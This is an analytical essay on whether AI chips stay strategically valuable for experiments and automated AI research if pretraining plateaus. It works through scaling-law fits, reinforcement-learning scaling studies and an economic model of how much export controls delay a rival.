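# Does compute stay valuable after a pretraining plateau? Experiments, automated AI research and the case for denying chips

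## Compute denial, the pretraining plateau and the two arguments

Compute denial is a policy of keeping a rival from getting AI chips or renting access to them, chiefly through export controls. The United States banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and, according to Lennart Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, its controls also cover chipmaking machinery and the services of leading manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Compute means the calculating capacity of AI chips, or the number of operations they perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips differ in power, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2023 model) with the same computing power.

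Much of the case for denying chips to a rival grew out of the observation that models improved when developers trained them with more compute. Since late 2024, some prominent researchers have argued that pretraining, the largest stage of training, is running out of returns. If they are right, the chips being withheld may be losing value. There are two arguments that chips will stay valuable even so. Developers need them to run the many experiments it takes to find better algorithms, and AI systems that do research turn chips directly into research work.

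### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together predict text. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and other data and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position, while the training program nudges the numbers to make the right token more probable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a small example. After the words "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a text, and average:

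loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Researchers call this average the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Pretraining needs many chips working together, often for months. Heim puts the size of clusters in 2025 at hundreds of thousands of chips.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems or pieces of code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning can also use a great deal of compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, explained in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this is because the attempts are long and the model learns relatively little from each one.

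Inference, or running the finished model for users, is another use of chips, alongside training and research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, need more inference compute per question than their predecessors did.

The final training run produces the model a company releases. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas, including small trials, failed runs and models that are never released. R&D compute covers the final training run and experiments, plus generating training data and running any AI systems that do research.

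Chips are only half of what determines a training run's result. The other half is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Its growth is algorithmic progress. If C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, then

effective compute = A × C

A laboratory that doubles A gets from its existing chips what previously took twice as many.

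### The plateau claim

The best-known source of the claim is Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to found the laboratory Safe Superintelligence (SSI). That November, Hu and Tong (2024) reported in the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that he said results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three unnamed sources also told them of delays and disappointing outcomes at major laboratories trying to surpass GPT-4.

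A month later Sutskever gave a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver. His central claim was that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He reasoned that compute keeps growing, but there is only one internet of data to train on.

A pretraining plateau is the supposed state in which spending more on pretraining adds little capability. It can have more than one cause, and Sutskever named a shortage of data.

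The claim seemed to gain support in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times more training compute than the last. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thought it very likely that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

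Epoch AI's explanation does not require a plateau, though. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million. The saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark, but it is enough to explain why a company in a hurry would put off scaling up pretraining for a while. That delay is weak evidence about whether more pretraining still improves models, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

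### Where the claim stands in late 2026

AI capability has kept rising. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable the leading models are. The index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and has risen at about that rate since. But it reflects everything developers do to a model, so it can't show how much of the rise came from pretraining.

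OpenAI's chief scientist released more direct evidence on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out dataset drawn from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8. By the formula above, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent on the correct token, and a loss of 0.8 to 45 per cent.

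In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times faster. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's figures therefore show a long, nearly flat stretch, much like the one Sutskever described, that ended abruptly.

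Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued. The chart doesn't quite show this, because it plots loss against time. A falling loss can come from more compute (C), better algorithms (A) or both, while the plateau claim is about how much extra compute helps. Raschka himself would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP.

The available explanations for the acceleration both give compute a role, but neither establishes how large it was. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute almost at once.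 On that account, the plateau came from one company's failure of execution rather than a limit of pretraining itself.

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that the held-out dataset is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token. thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern. Even a sound loss curve is an imperfect guide to capability, and it could flatten without capability reaching a plateau. In caveats reproduced by Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI says that nobody knows the lowest loss the data permit, and that near this floor the curve would flatten while each small gain might correspond to a larger jump in ability.

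Some people still make this claim. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a Stanford report of November 2026 found that scaling was hitting limits. Sutskever has softened his position, though. The Decoder (2025) reported that he said after the Patel interview that present methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

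No public estimates of training compute exist for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot plot capability against compute to check for a plateau. OpenAI's losses make it look unlikely that a general plateau arrived in 2026, but one could still arrive later, for instance when data run short. For policy, the plateau is a hypothetical, and the useful question is how valuable chips would be if it happened.

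### The inference and the two replies

The argument against compute denial is that chips matter because they allow bigger pretraining runs, so withholding them matters less once bigger runs stop helping.

The weak point is the opening premise, which mentions only one use of chips. A defender of denial can grant the plateau completely and point to research instead. Spelled out, that defence needs the following premises:

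1. Compute denial leaves the rival with less compute for research, and does not merely force it to serve fewer users.
2. Finding better algorithms takes large volumes of experiments, and harder thinking cannot make up for the missing ones.
3. AI systems can do a substantial part of AI research, and a country with more chips can run more of them.
4. Better algorithms go on raising capability after bigger pretraining runs have stopped doing so.
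5. The rival cannot copy the resulting advances quickly enough to close the gap.

The argument from experiments uses premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. The argument from automated AI research (AI systems doing work that human researchers and engineers did before) uses premise 3 instead of premise 2. Premises 1 to 3 connect chips to research, premise 4 connects research to capability, and premise 5 connects capability to a lasting gap between countries. Each argument fails if any of its premises fails.

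Premise 1 is easy to overlook. A country short of chips could ration its users' access to compute while keeping its laboratories well supplied.

Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 illustrates the need for experiments. OpenAI could have kept scaling post-training, or applied it to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes this would have taken more experiments than the company had the compute or time for. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and the constraint may have been time rather than chips. Still, even one of the best-supplied labs in the world may have been short of compute for experiments when pretraining mattered least to its plans.

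The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour, L (thinking and engineering by people or AI systems), and experiment compute, E, can replace each other. If σ is near 0, research needs both L and E, and a laboratory short of compute stalls however clever its staff. If σ is above 1, L can readily replace E, and a country with many good engineers can work around a chip shortage.

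Automation changes what a high σ implies, because it makes L depend on chips as well. If AI systems do most of the research, a country cannot replace chips with thought as easily, since most of the thought runs on chips. Each argument therefore partly makes up for the other's weakness. Both are weak only when σ is high and people still do most of the work.

Premise 4 has the best early evidence. If OpenAI's loss figures are sound, its pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet capability rose a great deal. thezvi credits almost all of that progress to post-training and reasoning models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is a forecast, and they admit that nobody knows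 to what extent further post-training depends on better pretraining. However, some algorithmic changes are scale-dependent improvements, which help more in larger training runs, so a plateau that stopped developers from making bigger runs would reduce the reward for finding them.

Premise 5 is about how ideas leak to rivals through published papers, departing staff and theft. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If these channels work quickly, the country with more chips funds discoveries that both sides soon use.

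### Heim and Sutskever on what chips buy

Heim led work on compute at the RAND Corporation when he wrote his essay in 2025. He predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. Controls can hold back a whole ecosystem more easily than they can stop a single training run. He compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units at higher cost and has less room to try new products. By his estimate, the United States had roughly ten times China's compute. He asks readers to picture AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's chips, and he lists AI research among their jobs.

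Most of Heim's argument would still hold after a plateau, because he attributes the advantage to total compute, not to the size of the largest run. The exception is his expectation that controls would have more effect if training clusters kept growing, since a plateau would remove that pressure. The ten-to-one figure also measures only chips, and the factory analogy can't show whether ten times as many AI workers would do anything like ten times as much useful research.

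Sutskever gives the sceptic's side of the argument from experiments. He told Patel that pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because adding compute and data produced a better model. With scale already so large, he thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, and that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He said researchers in the 1990s had lacked the compute to prove good ideas, but he now saw ideas as scarcer than compute. Research needs "some amount of compute", he said, but it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount ever, and he pointed to famous advances that had begun on a handful of chips.

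Patel objected that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was accepted only as people showed that it worked at larger and larger scales. He asked how a lab with fifty ideas would know which one was the next transformer. He added that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI's entire funding of $3 billion. Sutskever replied that rivals' big budgets go largely to inference and that their research is split among many products and projects, so the difference in compute for any one line of research is much smaller than it looks. His reply warrants some caution because he was defending his own company's prospects.

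He conceded that having much more compute helps in building the very best system, and that it becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm. In his view, a chip shortage would not necessarily stop a rival from finding the next paradigm, but it would put the rival at a disadvantage in refining the current one.

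## Which kinds of plateau leave research valuable

Whether experiments keep their value after a plateau depends on why pretraining stalled. Suppose that capability depends on effective compute and nothing else:

capability = f(A × C)

Doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) then has the same effect on capability as doubling training compute (C). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as equal elasticities, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in A raises capability by as much as a 1 per cent rise in C. So if raising C no longer improves capability, raising A doesn't either. A laboratory that would gain nothing from a training run ten times bigger would also gain nothing from an algorithm ten times more efficient, except a cheaper way to train the model it already has.

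This is a problem for the defence of compute denial, which assumes that better algorithms keep raising capability after bigger runs have stopped doing so (premise 4). Better algorithms can't do this if they are only more efficient.

The symmetry has an exception, which is scale-dependent improvement. The transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with the size of the run, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). A is then no longer a single number, and A and C can have different effects. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

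capability = min(A, C) × C

As long as A is smaller than C, better algorithms raise capability. Once A reaches C, further improvements can't raise capability above C² until the developer gets more compute. In this model, if training runs stop growing, algorithmic research eventually becomes worthless too.

They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because runs were growing at the time. Under a lasting compute shortage, researchers might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups do to some extent today, and a country cut off from chips would have a strong reason to do so.

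### Returns to effective compute run out

The worst case for research is that f itself flattens. Experiments that raise efficiency then only save money. A company that needs fewer chips for training can use the rest to serve more users, but the efficiency gains also help the side that is short of chips, which can then train a model at the ceiling. Denying chips would still limit how many copies of that model a rival could run, but not how good the model was.

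There is little evidence that this has happened. In a regression used by Cunningham and colleagues, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the relationship has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, with no flattening. However, data on training compute are scarce after 2024, when people began to talk of a plateau. OpenAI's pretraining losses began falling quickly again in February 2026, which is also evidence against a ceiling.

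### Good data runs out

Sutskever's explanation for the plateau was a shortage of text, and here the symmetry breaks down. A well-known formula shows why. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. Their formula for pretraining loss, in the rounded form that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reproduce, is

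loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even if both grew without limit. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size penalty is about 0.034 and the data penalty about 0.084. If no more data is available, spending ten times the compute on a model with ten times the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.018. Even an infinitely large model would lower it by only about 0.034. A method that made each token as useful as ten would lower it by about 0.040.

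These numbers serve only as arithmetic, because the 2022 fit was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found two errors: the rounding of the exponents distorted the predictions, and the fitting program had stopped too early. A validation exercise in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) yields yet another fit. The example comes out differently each time:

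| Fit | Loss saved by ten times the parameters | Loss saved by making each token worth ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.017 | 0.008 |

So we can't use the formula to decide which investment is better. All three fits also extrapolate a long way, since the largest models in the original set had only about 16 billion parameters. But in every version, if the amount of data is fixed, adding parameters can't push the loss below a certain floor. An algorithm that only makes training more compute-efficient leaves that floor in place, while one that gets more out of each token lowers it.

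In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether such algorithms exist, because web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, the models reached a small-scale version of a pretraining plateau. Repeating the data too often or making the model too large eventually raised the loss, because the models overfitted, learning the training text too closely and predicting new text worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

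Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. With that correction, larger models again performed better, and the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the limit to 3.27. They estimate that standard methods would need 5.17 times more data to match their best combination.

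Research had made extra compute useful again, and the improved methods used a lot of it, since an ensemble takes several training runs. On this evidence, a data shortage raises the value of both experiments and chips. But 200 million tokens is 1/75,000 of the 15 trillion in the example above, and the claim that the gains persist at larger scales is an extrapolation. A university group also found these methods using small models, so valuable experiments don't always need much compute.

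Researchers disagree about how much of this kind of progress to expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress has come from using data more efficiently, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge's view that most of the progress came from better data, such as better-filtered pretraining text. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but post-training data may be easier to expand, and AI systems could help make it.

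### The next run costs too much

A plateau can also occur when larger pretraining runs would still improve models, but the next step up costs more than a company will pay or needs more hardware than engineers can get to work together on one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives hardware capacity as one reason for the absence of very large models.

If pretraining plateaus because bigger runs are out of reach, experiments become more valuable, at least those that look for improvements that work at the current scale. A tenfold gain in efficiency delivers the same capability as a run ten times bigger. A country under export controls would reach this sort of plateau before its rival, so it would have more need of efficient algorithms but fewer chips to find them with.

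There is better evidence for this case than for a ceiling. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they didn't produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its competitors. That is some evidence of a plateau, though a single model could disappoint for many reasons. Overall, the leading developers had done little to test what much larger pretraining runs would do.

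Some people cite Google's Gemini 3 as proof that pretraining still brings gains. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and saw "no walls in sight", according to the investor Tunguz. Vinyals was promoting his own company's product, and his statement doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute.

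### Progress moves to post-training

Developers may also stop scaling up pretraining because something else brings larger gains. Epoch AI explains GPT-5 this way, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, took a similar view. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was waiting for reasoning to catch up. Experiments on pretraining efficiency then become somewhat less urgent, and experiments on post-training become more so. How much more depends on how reinforcement learning scales with compute.

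Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of this. They trained models on maths problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen problems that the model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b controls how steeply the pass rate climbs.

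An improvement can therefore raise the ceiling, R_max, or get the model to the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues found both kinds. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Generating attempts and updating the model at the same time, which keeps chips busier, left the ceiling about where it was but let the model reach it with much less compute. Once further spending on reinforcement learning stops helping, only the first kind of improvement adds capability. But when they removed components one at a time from their finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved, so a change that raises the ceiling a lot in one recipe may have little effect on it in another.

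The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), four times as much as its largest run. Early trials took about 4,000 GPU-hours each and later ones 16,000. These are small amounts for a nation, since a thousand chips could do the whole study in 17 days. But runs at the leading companies are much larger. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its successive reasoning models o1 and o3.

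Trials also have to be fairly large to be informative. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at small scale can end up worse at large scale. For instance, small batches of training problems gave faster progress early on, but performance levelled off at a lower point. A laboratory that could run only short trials might therefore choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting a curve to early results and extrapolating, which worked when they used the first half of a run to predict the rest.

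Later work shows the limits of that remedy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in maths, forecasts hold up well to about twice the compute used to fit them, but that they vary more in coding and planning. It adds that the levelling-off usually appears only at a scale far beyond what most developers short of compute can reach. A developer may therefore need a trial perhaps half the size of a big run to learn whether a method raises that run's ceiling. This is the best support that research on reinforcement learning gives to the argument from experiments.

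One set of trials also probably won't show how other models and tasks scale. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) says scaling depends on how the starting model interacts with the problems it trains on, and calls the subject "far less understood" than pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues from experiments in Craftax, a video game, that no scaling law holds for every environment. Results from a game may not apply to language models, but if this one does, developers will have to repeat their experiments whenever they move to a new kind of task.

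### Whether reinforcement learning will stall too

Toby Ord thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for pretraining. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. In *How well does RL scale*, he makes an educated guess that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute, compared with 100 times more for pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs so much more compute because the model learns so little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this cuts the information a model gains per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to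 1,000,000.

Ord attributes the rapid gains of the first reasoning models to their very low starting point. Once spending on reinforcement learning is no longer small, he expects most further gains to come from letting models reason for longer, which takes more inference compute. If he's right, chips keep much of their value after a plateau, but more for running models than for experiments.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Both objections seem fair. Ord's ratios come from a handful of models and describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, so better algorithms could change them. But Epoch AI itself warned in September 2025 that post-training compute, which by one estimate could grow tenfold every four months, couldn't keep growing that fast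 for much more than a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since then, though OpenAI's renewed progress in pretraining contributed to the rise.

A stall in pretraining could also hold back reinforcement learning directly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where varying both stages takes little compute. The researchers pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. A smaller test with a language model trained on maths text showed the same pattern.

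They also asked how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. That fits a shift towards post-training as pretraining yields less. But if the relationship holds for much larger models, moving chips to post-training can't fully make up for a pretraining plateau, because each chip produces less improvement when the starting model is weaker.

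### What experiments have to achieve

On a chart of capability against effective compute, buying chips and making ordinary efficiency gains both move a developer along the same curve. A method that gets more out of scarce data, raises the ceiling of reinforcement learning or replaces pretraining with something better produces a new, higher curve. If cost alone is holding up the next run, moving along the old curve is still very valuable. But if the old curve has gone flat, the argument that compute stays valuable for experiments works only if experiments can find a method that raises the curve.

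## Models of how a chip shortage slows research

A rival country short of chips has to look for such a method with fewer experiments than its competitors can run. Economists have a standard equation for how research inputs turn into progress, which can be used to estimate how far behind that country would fall. Several of the equation's terms are hard to measure, so its estimates are rough. It is more useful for showing which facts matter and when they matter.

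### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress in AI algorithms with

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (A) improves. F is research effort, which combines experiment compute (E) with research labour (L). θ (theta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

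φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ is 1, a given amount of effort always raises A by the same percentage. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Above 1, discoveries make later discoveries easier.

λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for the waste that comes from doing many things at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the speed.

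Whitfill and Wu assume that F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both E and L doubles F. They also assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. These two assumptions give

F = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into the simpler F = E^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. A 1 per cent rise in E then raises research effort by γ per cent.

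γ, the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more compute, can be estimated from a laboratory's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory does its research at the lowest possible cost, compute's share of its research spending equals γ. If the two differed, the laboratory could spend less for the same effort by moving money from one input to the other. The method works less well for a laboratory under export controls, which may be unable to buy as many chips as it wants at the going price.

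### A chip cut while people do the research

Suppose a country loses four-fifths of its chips, keeps all its researchers and divides the remaining chips between uses as before. E falls by a factor d = 5 and L stays the same. In the Cobb-Douglas form, F falls by d^γ, so progress slows by a factor of

d^(γλ)

With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, that is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. The country makes about 45% of its former progress, much more than a fifth.

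The slowdown depends on σ. The table shows how many times slower progress becomes for other values of σ, with γ still at 0.5, λ still at 1, and units chosen so that E and L are equal before the cut.

| σ | Fivefold cut | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Very large | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The deeper the cut, the more σ matters. If σ is above 1, the formula implies that a country could lose all its chips and still make progress. At σ = 2, its research would continue at a quarter of its former speed. That can't be right for AI research, because nobody can test an idea without chips. A value of σ estimated from modest changes is therefore a poor guide to very deep cuts.

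The result is also sensitive to γ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of about 0.67, leaving about a third for compute. With that weight and σ = 1, a fivefold cut slows progress by a factor of only 1.7.

A country could also try to make up for a chip shortage by hiring more researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas form, offsetting a fivefold cut in compute would take five times as many researchers if γ is 0.5, and about 2.2 times as many if γ is a third. In a thread started by the pseudonymous writer Archimedes (*Archimedes's Shortform*, 2025), the commenter cubefox argued that a firm with twice the compute doesn't necessarily beat a firm with twice the researchers, and that Chinese firms have cheaper labour.

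Another commenter there, ryan_greenblatt, replied that chips work in parallel far better than employees do. He values faster staff more than extra compute. He guessed that AI companies would value doubling their compute as much as having staff who work 1.6 times as fast, and thought 1.35 times was also plausible. But hiring doesn't make anyone faster, and he expects each additional employee to be somewhat weaker than the last. If he is right, the hiring figures above are too low, perhaps by a lot.

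### A chip cut when AI systems do the research

To bring in AI researchers, Whitfill and Wu write labour as

L = H + A × K/c

H is human labour, K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. A appears because they assume that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate quantities, which seems more realistic because a method can improve one without improving the other.

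Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so H no longer counts, and cut the chips fivefold again. There are a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. Because F has constant returns, research effort falls to exactly a fifth, and progress slows by a factor of

d^λ

This result does not depend on σ or γ. Substitution only helps when one input becomes scarcer than the other, and here both become scarce together. Moving chips between experiments and AI researchers would not help either, because if the division was the best one before the cut, it still is afterwards. Whether thinking can replace experiments therefore matters mainly while people do the thinking.

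If AI systems supply half the labour when the fivefold cut comes, with γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, progress slows by a factor of about 2.9. This is closer to the all-human case (2.2) than to the fully automated one (5), because the remaining people make up for some of the lost AI researchers.

The important unknown is then λ. One relevant estimate comes from a commenter on Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, who expected a fivefold cut in compute to make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with a fixed human staff and about 3.5 times slower once AI research is fully automated.

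The commenter reached the first figure by giving compute an exponent of 0.5, or 0.43 using numbers from a survey connected with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Raising 5 to those powers gives 2.2 and 2.0. For the automated case, the commenter reasoned that a chip shortage reduces the number of AI researchers that can run at once, but not their speed or quality. Because having ten times as many workers is less valuable than having workers who are ten times as fast, the commenter gave the loss of researchers an exponent of only 0.25. Adding this to the 0.5 for compute gives 0.75, which implies a slowdown of 3.3 times. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5, expecting experiments to matter more under full automation and a shortage to have some effect on the AI researchers' speed too.

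A slowdown of 3.5 times from a fivefold cut corresponds to a total exponent of about 0.78, or λ = 0.78 in the research equation, which is a moderate penalty for working in parallel. These are one person's judgements, and the exponents come from intuition and a survey rather than from measured research output. Still, both the estimate and the equation imply that automation makes a given chip cut more damaging. Automation makes the slowdown 1.75 times as large on the commenter's figures, and 2.2 times as large in the equation with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

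### From lost speed to lost time

A slowdown of 2.2 times sounds as though the gap between two countries would widen for ever. It wouldn't, if the country under controls goes on adding chips and staff at the old rate after the cut. Suppose its research effort was growing at a steady rate g, and a one-off cut divides that effort by D. From then on, its effort at any date equals what it would have had some years earlier without the cut. The number of years is

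delay = ln(D)/g

Algorithmic efficiency eventually falls behind by the same number of years. θ, φ and λ drop out of the formula because they determine how much progress a year of research brings, and a country that follows the old path one year late still makes that progress, only a year later.

The growth rates come from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year and that staff at leading laboratories grew two to three times a year. They calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. Take 2.5 times a year for staff and equal weights. With human researchers, a fivefold chip cut divides effort by 2.2, and

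delay = ln(2.24) / (½ ln 3.3 + ½ ln 2.5) = 0.80/1.06 ≈ 0.8 years

If every input is compute, effort falls fivefold and grows 3.3 times a year, so

delay = ln(5)/ln(3.3) = 1.61/1.19 ≈ 1.35 years

The next table gives the same calculation for other cuts in compute. ryan_greenblatt thought that well-enforced export controls could plausibly reduce the compute of Chinese AI companies by a factor of 3, and by more in the longer term. A factor of 10 matches Heim's estimate of the American advantage in 2025.

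| Cut in chips | Delay with human researchers | Delay if all inputs are compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |

Delay grows slowly with the size of the cut, because each halving of a rival's chips adds the same number of months. The figures for human researchers also depend on how fast staff numbers grow. Whitfill and colleagues use a slower growth rate for OpenAI, a factor of 1.6 a year, and at that rate a fivefold cut would cause a delay of about a year.

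The full delay takes time to build up, because the country keeps the knowledge it had before the cut. If all inputs are compute and λ is 1, a country that will end up 16 months behind is about 8 months behind after one year and 13 months behind after two. Controls that start shortly before some decisive advance would therefore do little to slow the rival's progress on algorithms.

A delay in years also doesn't show how large the gap in efficiency is. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress for leading models that range from a 2.5-fold to a 10-fold gain in efficiency a year. A rival 16 months behind would need about 3.4 times as much compute for the same result at the low end of that range, and about 22 times as much at the high end.

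The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how a plateau changes the effect of denying chips. Before a plateau, a fivefold cut in chips leaves a rival with both less training compute and worse algorithms. Suppose that training runs grow as fast as the chip stock and that algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research effort, which is roughly the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues use. With human researchers, the rival's effective compute then lags by about 13 months. Once both countries reach the scale at which bigger training runs stop helping, only the 9-month lag in algorithms remains. If compute is the only research input, the lag is 16 months both before and after the plateau.

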